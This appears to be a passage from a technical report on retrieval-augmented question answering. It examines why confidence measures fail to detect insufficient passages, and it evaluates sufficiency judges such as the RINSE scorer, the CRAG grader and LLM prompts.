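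A plausible span also gets more probability when no other span is a strong candidate, as with "2019" in d3. Sampling more answers doesn't help if nearly all of them repeat that year.

Memory is harder to deal with because the confidence may be justified. A model that learned Bong's birth year in training can correctly answer "1969" with a probability near 1 when given only d1 and d3. Better calibration wouldn't change this. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. A perfectly calibrated model should still assign high probability to a correct answer it memorized.

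The table shows how each measure can mislead when the passages are d1 and d3.

| Measure | Reader copies "2019" | Reader recalls "1969" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | High, because no other year competes | High, because the model knows the year |
| Predictive and semantic entropy | Low, because the samples agree | Low, because the samples agree |
| P(True) | High if the model repeats its mistake when checking | High, and rightly so |
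| P(IK) | High if the model wrongly expects to succeed | High, and rightly so |
| Stated confidence | High if the model doesn't notice the gap | High, and rightly so |

### Uncertainty can fall when the added text is irrelevant

Soudani and colleagues measured how uncertainty changes when a reader receives passages. They tested two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on about 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, sampling ten answers per question. The table gives average uncertainty on PopQA, a dataset of questions about mostly obscure people and things. The random passage was drawn from the whole collection, and the gold passage was the summary of the relevant Wikipedia page.

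| Model and measure | No passage | Random passage | Gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 |
| Llama 2, eigenvalue score | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |
| Mistral, eigenvalue score | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The last row shows that Mistral's samples agreed with one another just as much when the passage was random as when it was about the right subject.

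The comparison with no passage is less reliable because the prompts differed. With a passage, the model was told to answer in at most ten tokens and was allowed to use its memory. Without one, it was only told to answer. The stricter instruction may have made the samples more alike. The random and gold columns use the same prompt, and Llama 2 was clearly less uncertain with the gold passage, so uncertainty does carry some information about relevance.

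Irrelevant text can raise or lower a model's confidence. On TriviaQA, a random passage raised the predictive entropy of both models. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in retrieval systems, added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each system had retrieved, and most systems became less accurate and less certain on two of three datasets. *NOVA* (2026) found that adding noise passages to the gold passage raised stated confidence on average. Because the effect varies in direction, a change in confidence after adding passages is not good evidence that they contain the answer.

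### Five axioms for how uncertainty should change

Soudani and colleagues proposed five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a reader receives passages. The axioms assume that the passages are true and don't contradict one another. The example question asks for the name of Manchester United's stadium, which is Old Trafford. The passage gives this answer in every row except the last.

The last two columns give results for Llama 2 on PopQA. The first four rows use passages from a standard retriever, and the last row uses random passages.

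| Axiom | Answer without and with the passage | Uncertainty should | Average semantic entropy | Questions that followed the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | Old Trafford, Old Trafford | fall | 3.79 → 3.16 | 72% |
| 2. Negatively consistent | Wembley, Wembley | rise | 4.10 → 3.38 | 32% |
| 3. Positively changed | Wembley, Old Trafford | fall | 5.09 → 3.01 | 94% |
| 4. Negatively changed | Old Trafford, Wembley | rise | 4.19 → 3.41 | 29% |
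| 5. Neutrally consistent | same answer, unrelated passage | stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 | |

Uncertainty fell in all of the first four rows, so the measure satisfied the axioms that require a fall and broke the two that require a rise. The other methods mostly did the same, and none fully satisfied the fifth axiom. In the fifth row, semantic entropy rose when a random passage left the answer unchanged. It fell in the earlier averages over all the questions, so that fall must come from questions where the random passage changed the answer.

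The fourth axiom covers the most harmful case, where a model correctly answers "Old Trafford" from memory, reads a passage that confirms it, and switches to "Wembley". On questions where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the gold passage, average semantic entropy fell from 4.83 to 3.69. A system that rejected answers with entropy above 4.2 would reject a typical right answer given before the passage and accept the wrong one that replaced it.

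There are exceptions. On TriviaQA, for example, the predictive entropy of Llama 2 rose from 0.89 to 1.36 when right answers turned wrong, as the fourth axiom requires. The main test sorted cases by comparing answers with the gold answer, without checking what the passages said, so some apparent violations may involve passages that never addressed the question. But Soudani and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the test using an entailment model to detect contradictions between passage and answer.

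Newer models do not always show even the fall that the first axiom requires. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examined questions that three larger models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents significantly raised the probability of the answer in seven of 12 model-dataset combinations, but for none of the three models on Natural Questions.

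A measure that satisfied all five axioms still wouldn't detect insufficient passages. If a model remembers that Bong was born in 1969 and receives an unrelated passage, the fifth axiom requires its uncertainty to stay low. That requirement is right for predicting whether the answer is correct, but it makes an insufficient passage look sufficient.

### A correction that checks the passages

Soudani and colleagues also propose a correction. Let r₁ be the answer without passages and r₂ the answer with them. The function E(r₁, r₂) measures how far the two answers mean the same thing, and R(r) measures how far the passages support answer r, both from 0 to 1. The corrected uncertainty is

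U_cal = (k₄ − α) · U, where α = k₁ E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ R(r₁) + k₃ R(r₂).

The best version computes R with MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, and sets k₁ to k₄ at 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. If the reader keeps "Old Trafford" and the passage fully supports it, α is 1.00 and the correction multiplies the uncertainty by 0.20. If the reader switches to "Wembley", only R(r₁) contributes, so α is 0.05 and the multiplier is 1.15.

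With Llama 2, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for predicting correct answers from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. The gains were smaller with Mistral, and its AUROC on TriviaQA fell by about a point. The fourth axiom still held for only 41% of the PopQA questions, up from 29%.

Almost all of the weight is on R(r₂), which checks whether the passages support the new answer, and reducing that weight consistently lowered the AUROC. The improvement therefore comes mainly from information that the confidence measure lacked. The method also has to run the reader a second time, without passages.

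### Confidence in answers about invented news

Memory can't explain every failure, as tests on the invented news of NeoQA show. Chen and colleagues tested four scores that need a generated answer, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that first wrote one answer from the full passage set:

- P(True), the probability that the model judges this answer true.
- Attribution, the highest probability from an entailment model that any one passage supports the sentence "the answer to [question] is [answer]".
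- Semantic entropy, based on this answer and five samples.
- The lowest token probability in the answer, a signal taken from a retrieval method called FLARE.

The table gives their pairwise accuracy.

| Test set | P(True) | Attribution | Semantic entropy | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | 0.520 | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| MuSiQue | 0.571 | 0.551 | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| HotpotQA | 0.590 | 0.570 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
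| IIRC | 0.607 | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.627 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.670 | 0.699 | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.854 | 0.929 | 0.589 | 0.666 |

On NeoQA, all four scores are close to guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model staying confident in answers that its passages don't support.

Attribution and P(True) do much better on the new Wikipedia articles, where many of the unanswerable questions contain a name that the passage lacks. If the reader answers such a question with a date belonging to someone else, an entailment model can easily detect that the passage doesn't support the answer. Attribution is the only one of the four that uses a separate model to compare the answer with the passages. It does poorly on HotpotQA and MuSiQue partly because it takes one passage at a time.

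All four scores in the NeoQA result depend on answers from one very small model, which weakens the result as evidence against confidence. The same model's direct yes-or-no judgment of sufficiency did no better, so the failure isn't specific to confidence. But the likelihood of the question given each passage, computed with the same model, scored 0.699, so the model's probabilities did contain some useful information about these passages that the confidence scores didn't capture.

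### When low perplexity points the wrong way

Confidence can work well for detecting answers that depart from evidence in the passages. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, had models answer from retrieved passages, then prompted them to insert one unsupported detail, such as a different name or date. They matched the faithful and edited answers by length so that length could not distinguish them. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81–0.91 across four models and two datasets.

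Another experiment gave the models fewer passages and examined unsupported answers that arose without editing. An AUROC below 0.5 means that unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones, so the model was more confident in the unsupported answers.

| Model and dataset | Edited answers | One passage | Two passages | Four passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 0.908 | 0.285 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
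| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 0.878 | 0.200 | 0.757 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.883 | not reported | 0.634 | 0.620 |

Ansari and Agrahari read the one-passage answers and found two common causes of the reversal. In some cases, the passage lacked the decisive fact and the model supplied a plausible answer from memory. In others, the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage didn't support. Those replies are labeled unsupported, although declining was the right response to an insufficient passage, so part of the reversal comes from the labeling.

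The one-passage figures are also imprecise. Each is based on 100 answers, and the Qwen test compares 93 unsupported answers with only seven supported ones. The 95% interval for the 0.200 is 0.07 to 0.40. Even so, both intervals are entirely below 0.5.

The high scores on edited answers probably overstate how well perplexity detects ordinary errors, because a model assigns high probability to its own mistakes but usually not to an editor's changes. On 875 answers that people had checked for unsupported claims, perplexity's average AUROC was only 0.58.

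### Confidence predicts correctness better than answerability

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested how well a model's confidence predicts whether it will answer an answerable question correctly, and how well it predicts whether a question is answerable at all. The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, such as philosophical ones. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters each answered up to 150 questions of each kind. For each prediction, Wagner trained a simple classifier on two confidence measures, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token.

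| Model | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The gap has the same direction in every model, but the samples are small and the 95% intervals for the two columns overlap in every model except Gemma. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states predicted answerability far better, scoring 0.97–0.99, although much of that signal was also available from the questions' wording.

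On a standardized scale, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.77 when it answered correctly, −0.23 when it got an answerable question wrong and −0.05 when the question was unanswerable. A single threshold can separate the correct answers from the other two groups, but it can't separate wrong answers to answerable questions from attempts at unanswerable ones. Those two problems call for different fixes in a retrieval system, such as a better reader for the first and more documents for the second.

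Wagner tested questions without passages, so extending his result to retrieval requires an argument. A confidence measure reflects how far one answer stands out from others, and an answer can stand out whether or not the input justifies it. This argument is plausible and consistent with the results on NeoQA, but a model given passages could also check its answer against them, which Wagner's test doesn't cover.

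His results also support using confidence for its original purpose, predicting whether an answer is correct. An AUROC of about 0.8 is useful to a system that only needs to avoid wrong answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted its errors on multiple-choice questions and was also by far the best predictor of when it would abstain. If reader models generally use confidence to decide when to abstain, their abstentions will have the same weaknesses as their confidence, which can be high when they remember an answer that the passages don't contain.

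### Asking the model whether it can answer

Asking a model directly whether it can answer a question sometimes gives a better signal of answerability. Wagner tested P(IK) by asking "Can you correctly answer the following question?" and reading the probability of "yes". On SelfAware, P(IK) had an AUROC for answerability of 0.88 with Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59–0.66 with the three Qwen models. P(True) scored 0.62–0.78.

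Some of that success may reflect the dataset. A classifier that used only counts of the words in each question reached 0.87 on SelfAware, because the dataset's two kinds of question come from different sources. Wagner therefore also used CREPE, in which all the questions come from the same Reddit forum and some rest on a false premise. The word-count classifier reached only 0.59 on CREPE.

| Signal on CREPE | AUROC across the five models |
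|---|---|
| Trained classifier on answer confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Premise check | 0.43–0.67 |

The premise check tests whether a question rests on a false premise. Qwen2.5 7B gave sound questions an average probability of 0.93 of being sound, but it also gave questions with false premises an average of 0.84.

A stronger instruction made both models more willing to object but barely helped them distinguish false premises from sound questions. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of 120 false premises. When Wagner told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5 7B was not selective at all, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

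P(IK) has a further drawback with passages, because a model that remembers "1969" should reply yes when asked whether it can answer the question, whatever the passages contain. We would have to ask about the passages instead, and the result would no longer measure the model's confidence in an answer.

### Stated confidence in recent models

The best recent models state their confidence more accurately than older ones did, at least on some tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored frontier models on multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Two models scored better than the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst, 0.367. Newer models were not always better calibrated.

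*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match anonymous answers to their authors' ages. GPT-4o was 25% accurate with an average confidence of 0.86, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was 63% accurate with an average confidence of 0.64. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined some of the tasks, which GPT-4o never did. But DeepSeek V4, another recent model, was highly confident despite its low accuracy and never declined.

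Neither test removes the evidence for an answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) comes closer with a legal test in which some items have no correct option. GPT-6 Luna still picked an option on 60% of those items, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Abstaining whenever confidence was below 0.90 removed many of the wrong picks, but a team needs labeled cases to find a threshold that works.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six frontier models folders of synthetic financial documents to search and required an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. Accuracy was 83–89% when a folder held only the needed documents and 68–81% when it also held many others. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The needed documents were always in the folder, so the test shows overconfidence after a difficult search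 but doesn't cover collections that lack the answer.

A system's stated confidence can also depend on whether an insufficient passage is incomplete or irrelevant. *I Don't Know* (2026) tested retrieval systems on 30 questions with relevant, incomplete or irrelevant context. A basic system using a GPT model answered confidently on 22 questions with relevant context and on 19 with incomplete context. A similar system using a Mistral model dropped from 19 to 8. With irrelevant context, four versions of the GPT system expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 runs, and four versions of the Mistral system did so in all 120. The sample is small, but a check that used only irrelevant context would have missed how often the basic GPT system answered confidently from incomplete context.

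### Signs that confidence is misleading a system

A team can look for these problems in its own system by rerunning the reader on a few hundred labeled questions.

1. **Confidence hardly changes when the needed passage is removed.** Replace it with a near miss and compare the two scores for the same question. If the sufficient set scores higher only about half the time, the score doesn't detect the gap.
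2. **The reader gives the same confident answer with no passages.** The answer probably comes from memory. It may be right, but its confidence is not evidence about the passages.
3. **Confidence rises with random passages.** Keep the prompt and answer length fixed, so that the added text is the only change.
4. **Confident wrong answers are phrases of the right type from related passages.** A birth year that turns out to be the date of an award is a typical example. Sampling more answers won't expose the error if they all repeat the same phrase.
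5. **The AUROC is high for correctness but near 0.5 for sufficiency.** Compute both from the same scores. A dashboard that reports only the first can hide the failure completely.
6. **The score gets worse as retrieval gets worse.** Compare questions whose passages are mostly sufficient with those whose passages mostly are not. An AUROC below 0.5 in the second group suggests that the reader is most confident when it ignores the passages.
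7. **Confidence drops for off-topic passages but not for incomplete ones.** The score is then detecting relevance, and it will accept a set such as d1 and d3.

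## Judging the passages with a separate model

All the confidence measures above start from an answer. A sufficiency judge is a separate model that runs before the reader answers and uses only the question and the passages to decide whether the passages are enough to answer the question.

Judging the passages before the reader answers avoids three problems that Chen and colleagues see in relying on the reader. The system spends no time on an answer it will have to discard, facts the reader remembers don't count as evidence that the passages contain the answer, and a team can keep the same judge when it replaces its reader, even if the new reader is available only through an API.

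The drawback is that the judge has no candidate answer to look for in the passages. *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a verifier that takes the question, a candidate answer and the whole passage set, and checks whether the set supports the answer. Checking a given answer is probably easier, but the system has to generate that answer first. A rejection also doesn't necessarily mean that the passages are insufficient, because the reader may have picked a wrong answer from a sufficient set.

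### Signals from the retriever

The signals that take the least computation are by-products of the search. Query performance prediction methods estimate the quality of a list of search results without relevance labels. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) tested five of these methods on 3,610 Natural Questions queries. They defined the usefulness of the passages as the reader model's F1 with the top two passages minus its F1 with none.

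The table gives the rank correlation between each signal and usefulness across three retrieval setups. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering.

| Signal | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | Score of the highest-ranked passage | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| NQC | Spread of the retrieval scores | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| DenseQPP | How closely the vectors for the question and passages cluster | 0.10 to 0.20 |
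| A-Pair-Ratio | Similarity among the top 5 of 100 results, compared with the bottom 5 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| BERT-QPP | A trained model's prediction of ranking quality from the text | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| All five combined | | 0.20 to 0.22 |

The correlations generally weakened as the number of passages rose from two to ten. One example shows why relevance can mislead. The question is who won the most MVP awards in the NBA, and a relevant passage describes a player who won the award a record six times but refers to him only as "he". The reader, Llama 3 8B, correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without passages but answered incorrectly when given this one.

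*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) found a similar pattern with two readers and three datasets. Predictors that used only the question and word statistics had correlations near zero with the gain from retrieval, and those based on the retrieval scores mostly reached 0.1–0.2. Agreement between the retriever's ranking and a stronger ranking model's was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.3 at best. A BERT-type model that read the question and the top five passages did better still, at 0.12–0.50, but it was trained on 24,000 questions for each combination of dataset, reader, retriever and quality measure.

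Neither study measures sufficiency directly. If a reader can already answer a question without retrieval, sufficient passages bring no gain, so even a perfect sufficiency score would correlate imperfectly with usefulness. The low figures therefore show that these signals are poor guides to whether retrieval will help, and they give no reason to expect the signals to predict sufficiency any better. For systems where a model writes its own search queries, *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) likewise reports that the predicted quality of the first search correlates positively but imperfectly with the quality of the final answer.

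### Grading passages for relevance

A relevance grader judges passages by their text instead of the retriever's scores. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (CRAG; Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) builds a well-known grader from T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. It gives each question-passage pair a score from −1 to 1. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system labels the retrieval "Correct" and keeps the passages. If all of them score below a lower threshold, it labels the retrieval "Incorrect" and searches the web instead. In all other cases, it labels the retrieval "Ambiguous" and combines the passages with web results.

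With the *Parasite* question, a high score for d1 would be enough to make the retrieval "Correct", even without d2. The training labels make this more likely. For PopQA, the positive examples came from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such passages are not always relevant. The negative examples were other retrieved passages. The labels therefore don't distinguish a passage about the right person from one that states the needed fact.

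*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) ran the original grader with a different reader on 1,385 PopQA questions.

| Grade | Questions | Reader's answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

The "Correct" grade is clearly informative, but the other two are in the wrong order. The reader's memory explains part of this, since it still answered 73% of the questions about countries correctly when the grader had rejected every passage. The opposite failure occurred on the 40 questions about religion, where the grader most often marked the retrievals "Correct" but the reader answered only 5.0% of the questions correctly.

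Yalavarthi also measured how much each word contributed to the score and concluded that the grader mainly matches names. In "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the word "Henry" raised the score when the passage was Feilden's article and lowered it when the passage was about mitochondria. A correct passage for "Who directed Titanic?" scored low, apparently because film titles were rare in the training data. The analysis covers only nine examples, but it is consistent with results on a science test with few personal names, where the grader rated 88.3% of the questions "Ambiguous".

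In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the CRAG grader's pairwise accuracy averaged 0.632, ranging from 0.549 on NeoQA to 0.794 on the new Wikipedia articles. The best relevance grader was the 7-billion-parameter critic from Self-RAG, a system that trains a model to assess its own retrieved passages. It averaged 0.746 when each set was given the highest relevance score of any passage in it. Relevance and sufficiency overlap enough that a good relevance grader does much better than chance, but it has the same trouble with multi-hop questions as other scores for single passages.

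### Asking a large model whether the passages suffice

Joren and colleagues put the question of sufficiency directly to a large language model. Their prompt asks for a label of 1 if the context is sufficient to infer the answer and 0 if it is not. Before giving the label, the model has to:

1. list the questions that someone would need to settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic;
2. answer each of them from the references;
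3. write an explanation.

The prompt also states the date of the question, because phrases like "this year" depend on it. In a worked example, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the references, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated until 2001, so the label is 1. The model would split the *Parasite* question into two, first who directed the film and then when that person was born. d1 and d3 don't answer the second question.

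One study compared several methods on its 115 human-labeled cases. Precision is the share of accepted cases whose passages were sufficient to answer the question, and recall is the share of cases with sufficient passages that the method accepted.

| Method | Needs the gold answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the worked example | no | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
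| FLAMe, 24 billion parameters | no | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | no | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Entailment model, 11 billion parameters | yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Gold answer string appears | yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

The best judge was given only the question and the passages, yet it beat both methods that had the gold answer. The sample is small, though, and the 95% interval for the judge's score of 93.0% runs from about 87% to 96%. The entailment model's score is, if anything, too high, because Joren and colleagues chose its threshold to give the best F1 on these same cases.

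FLAMe, a model trained to evaluate text, has a short context window. Joren and colleagues therefore split the passages into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole set as sufficient if FLAMe judged any chunk sufficient. Gemini read all the passages at once. The chunking rule fails if d1 and d2 fall into different chunks, since neither chunk is sufficient on its own. It also becomes less reliable as the set grows, as does the similar rule for single passages. The published FLAMe prompt swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so anyone reusing it should check the wording.

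The 93% figure may not carry over to multi-hop questions, because the 115 cases came from four datasets that did not include MuSiQue or HotpotQA. When the researchers applied the Gemini judge to 500 answerable MuSiQue questions, it labeled 55.4% of the passage sets insufficient, although the dataset is built so that the passages contain every needed fact. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reader, answered 49.5% of those cases correctly. Memory and lucky guesses account for some of these answers, but the judge probably also rejected many sets that were sufficient.

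### The same prompt in 2026

Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt on their six datasets. Its average pairwise accuracy was 0.784 with GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model released in September 2026, but 0.540, barely above chance, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

GPT-6 Luna's pairwise accuracy of 0.784 is not directly comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 93% in 2024, so the gap doesn't show that Luna judges passages worse. The 93% is the share of single cases labeled correctly. Pairwise accuracy is calculated on matched pairs of cases, and a yes-or-no judge gets half credit whenever it gives both cases in a pair the same label.

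The tie rule doesn't explain the lower figure, however. For yes-or-no labels, the pairwise score is the same average of two rates as the AUROC of a reader's abstentions, except that cases in more pairs count more. By that formula, Gemini's result on the 115 cases would still be about 0.93. The larger difference is in the cases, since people labeled the 115 by reading the text, whereas most of the labels in the 2026 test follow from how the datasets were built, and some are wrong. Chen and colleagues also cut each passage to 1,600 characters for GPT-6 Luna, which could have removed the needed fact from a set labeled sufficient.

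Ties matter more when comparing the judge with a method that outputs a graded score. GPT-6 Luna gave both sides the same label in 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The 57% must be NeoQA, the only dataset where its score, 0.676, is low enough to allow so many ties. So it ordered about 39% of the NeoQA pairs correctly and only 4% incorrectly. Its main problem there was ties, and a version that reported degrees of sufficiency might break many of them.

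The small model's result also depends partly on the format. The model took a median of 5.6 seconds per case to write out the questions and explanation. When Chen and colleagues gave it a short prompt and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word, its score rose to 0.664, and the time fell to a small fraction of a second.

### How RINSE works

Chen and colleagues' scorer, RINSE, is meant to do the same job with small models on one graphics processor. It adds up the scores from three checks, each designed to catch a different kind of gap.

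The content check tests whether the passages cover every part of the question. It splits the question into overlapping windows of four word pieces and finds the best match for each window in any one passage. It scores matches both by shared words, with rare words counting more, and with a ranking model of 118 million parameters. A small classifier trained on matched pairs combines the two sets of scores into one number, so a single badly covered window can lower the result even if the rest match well.

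**The span check** is the extractive reader with a null score described earlier. It looks for a passage containing a phrase that it scores higher than "no answer".

**The cross-passage check** runs Qwen2.5-1.5B once on the question and the five highest-ranked passages, without generating text. It takes the model's internal state, a list of numbers, at the last token in layer 17 and measures how far that state extends along a fixed direction. The direction is the average difference between the states for sufficient and insufficient passage sets in the training data.

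The raw scores are on different scales and tend to grow with the number of passages. RINSE therefore corrects each one before adding them:

s(q, E) = Σ_r [h_r(q, E) − c_r(|E|) − μ_r] / σ_r.

Here h_r is the raw score from check r for question q and passage set E, and c_r is the score expected for a set of that size. The mean and standard deviation of the corrected training scores are μ_r and σ_r. The size correction is

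c_r(|E|) = α_r + β_r log(1 + |E|),

with α_r and β_r fitted to the training data. Suppose α_r = 1 and β_r = 2, using natural logs. The expected score is then 3.2 for two passages and 7.1 for 20. A raw score of 6 is 2.8 above expectation in the first case and 1.1 below it in the second.

This formula overcorrected for very large sets. The training sets had at most 22 passages, but NeoQA's have up to 120. Chen and colleagues therefore learned a flatter curve for larger sets in the span and cross-passage checks by adding 5 to 100 unrelated passages to training cases, which changes the size without changing the label. This and a change in how they trained the cross-passage check raised the NeoQA result from 0.673 to 0.773. They tested both changes on separate NeoQA validation data, so the dataset influenced the design even though the final test cases were new.

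The three checks have equal weights because the best check differs between datasets, and the kind of gap is unknown when the system is in use. The next table traces the *Parasite* example through the checks, with results inferred from their design rather than measured.

| Case | Content check | Span check | Cross-passage check |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 and d2 | High, since d1 covers the director and d2 the birth | High, because of "1969" | High if the model connects the passages through Bong's name |
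| d1 and d3 | Low, since neither passage mentions a birth | May accept "2019" | Low if the model notices the missing year |
| d1 and d2, but the question asks where he was born | Misled, since nearly every word matches | Low, since neither passage names a place | Low if the model notices the missing place |
| d2 and a passage about *Parasite*'s director that never names him | Misled, since every part has a match | Misled by "1969" | The only check that can detect the missing link |

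### Results and what lies behind them

For each dataset, Chen and colleagues fitted the content classifier, the direction and the corrections without any training cases from that dataset. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

| Test set | RINSE | Content check alone | Cross-passage check alone | GPT-6 Luna | Best earlier local method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.684 | 0.579 | 0.712 | 0.799 | 0.752 (Self-RAG) |
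| IIRC | 0.926 | 0.607 | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.688 (Self-RAG) |
| NeoQA | 0.773 | 0.799 | 0.583 | 0.676 | 0.699 (question likelihood) |
| HotpotQA | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.712 (question likelihood) |
| MuSiQue | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.702 | 0.788 | 0.759 (Self-RAG) |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.973 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.864 | 0.946 (question likelihood) |
| Average | 0.837 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.784 | 0.746 (Self-RAG) |

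RINSE has the highest average, and its weakest result, 0.684 on SQuAD 2.0, is slightly above GPT-6 Luna's weakest. It clearly loses on SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable questions to reuse the paragraph's words. Matching words helps little there, and adding the content check to the other two lowers the score from 0.716 to 0.684. On NeoQA and HotpotQA, the content check alone beats the sum of all three. Each check still raises the average over all six datasets, which falls to 0.817 without the cross-passage check, 0.799 without the span check and 0.779 without the content check.

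Some of RINSE's lead probably comes from how the test cases were built. On HotpotQA, the replacement passages share few words with the question, which the content check detects. In the 771 pairs where both sides had the same lowest word coverage, RINSE's score fell to 0.776, still above GPT-6 Luna's 0.709. On IIRC, its score fell from 0.926 to 0.773 in the 414 pairs with equal numbers of passages, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's 0.774. Its advantage on IIRC seems to come largely from set size, despite the correction.

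Extra passages weaken the score as well. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of every pair, RINSE's average fell from 0.847 to 0.804. (The starting figure differs from 0.837 because they also reordered the passages.) The score fell most on IIRC, from 0.925 to 0.790, and hardly changed on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

The test on the pairs from two real retrievers, described earlier, is more convincing because neither side contains a planted replacement. RINSE averaged 0.813 over five datasets, GPT-6 Luna 0.800, Self-RAG's critic 0.674 and question likelihood 0.661. Question likelihood was best on SQuAD 2.0, at 0.871, and GPT-6 Luna was best on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a multi-hop dataset, at 0.899. RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is small and could disappear if that model gave graded scores, but its lead over the other local methods is much larger.

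RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on an Nvidia A100, less time than any of the 12 readers took to produce a short answer. The slowest 5% of cases take at least 603 milliseconds, mostly because the ranking model compares every window with every passage. Long passage sets therefore take the longest to check, and on some datasets they are also the hardest to judge.

### Using the score as a gate

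Chen and colleagues tested whether the score leads to better decisions by using RINSE to filter questions for the 12 readers they had told to abstain. A reader received a question only if the score passed a threshold chosen on training data. The table shows the average over all 12 readers.

| | Reader alone | With RINSE as a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient cases answered | 63.6% | 51.1% |
| Sufficient cases answered | 86.1% | 78.3% |

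The gate also cut generation time by 13.3%. But the readers still answered half of the insufficient cases, and the gate blocked some answers that the passages supported. The average AUROC of the abstentions rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

This is probably because one threshold has to work across unrelated questions, and pairwise accuracy doesn't test that. The gate also gets no credit for stopping a case on which the reader would have abstained anyway.

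The gate's value depends on how often retrieval fails. If the passages were sufficient for 50 of 100 questions, the gate would prevent about six unsupported answers and lose about four supported ones. If they were sufficient for 90, it would prevent about one unsupported answer and lose seven supported ones. A team with a good retriever might therefore use a low score to trigger another search instead of an abstention, since an unnecessary search only takes extra time.

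### Naming what is missing

Another search works better if the query names the missing information. In *S2G-RAG*, the judge outputs a verdict and describes any gaps, giving each a category (such as a missing bridge or attribute), a target, a slot for the type of fact and a short description. Given only d1, the judge should report that the set is insufficient, with "Bong Joon-ho" as the target and "birth year" as the slot. The system appends those words to the original question and searches again, which makes it much more likely to find d2.

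A second model then picks useful sentences from the new documents by their numbers, so it can't rewrite them, and adds them to the evidence. The judge decides again using all the evidence. After at most four searches, the reader answers from the evidence collected.

The judge is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its training data came from running the system on training questions and saving the evidence after each search. This gave 2,804 usable examples, and the evidence was sufficient in about half of them. GPT-4o-mini labeled each example and described any missing information. The examples contain the repeated and irrelevant text that builds up during real searches, so the judge trains on the kind of input it will later receive.

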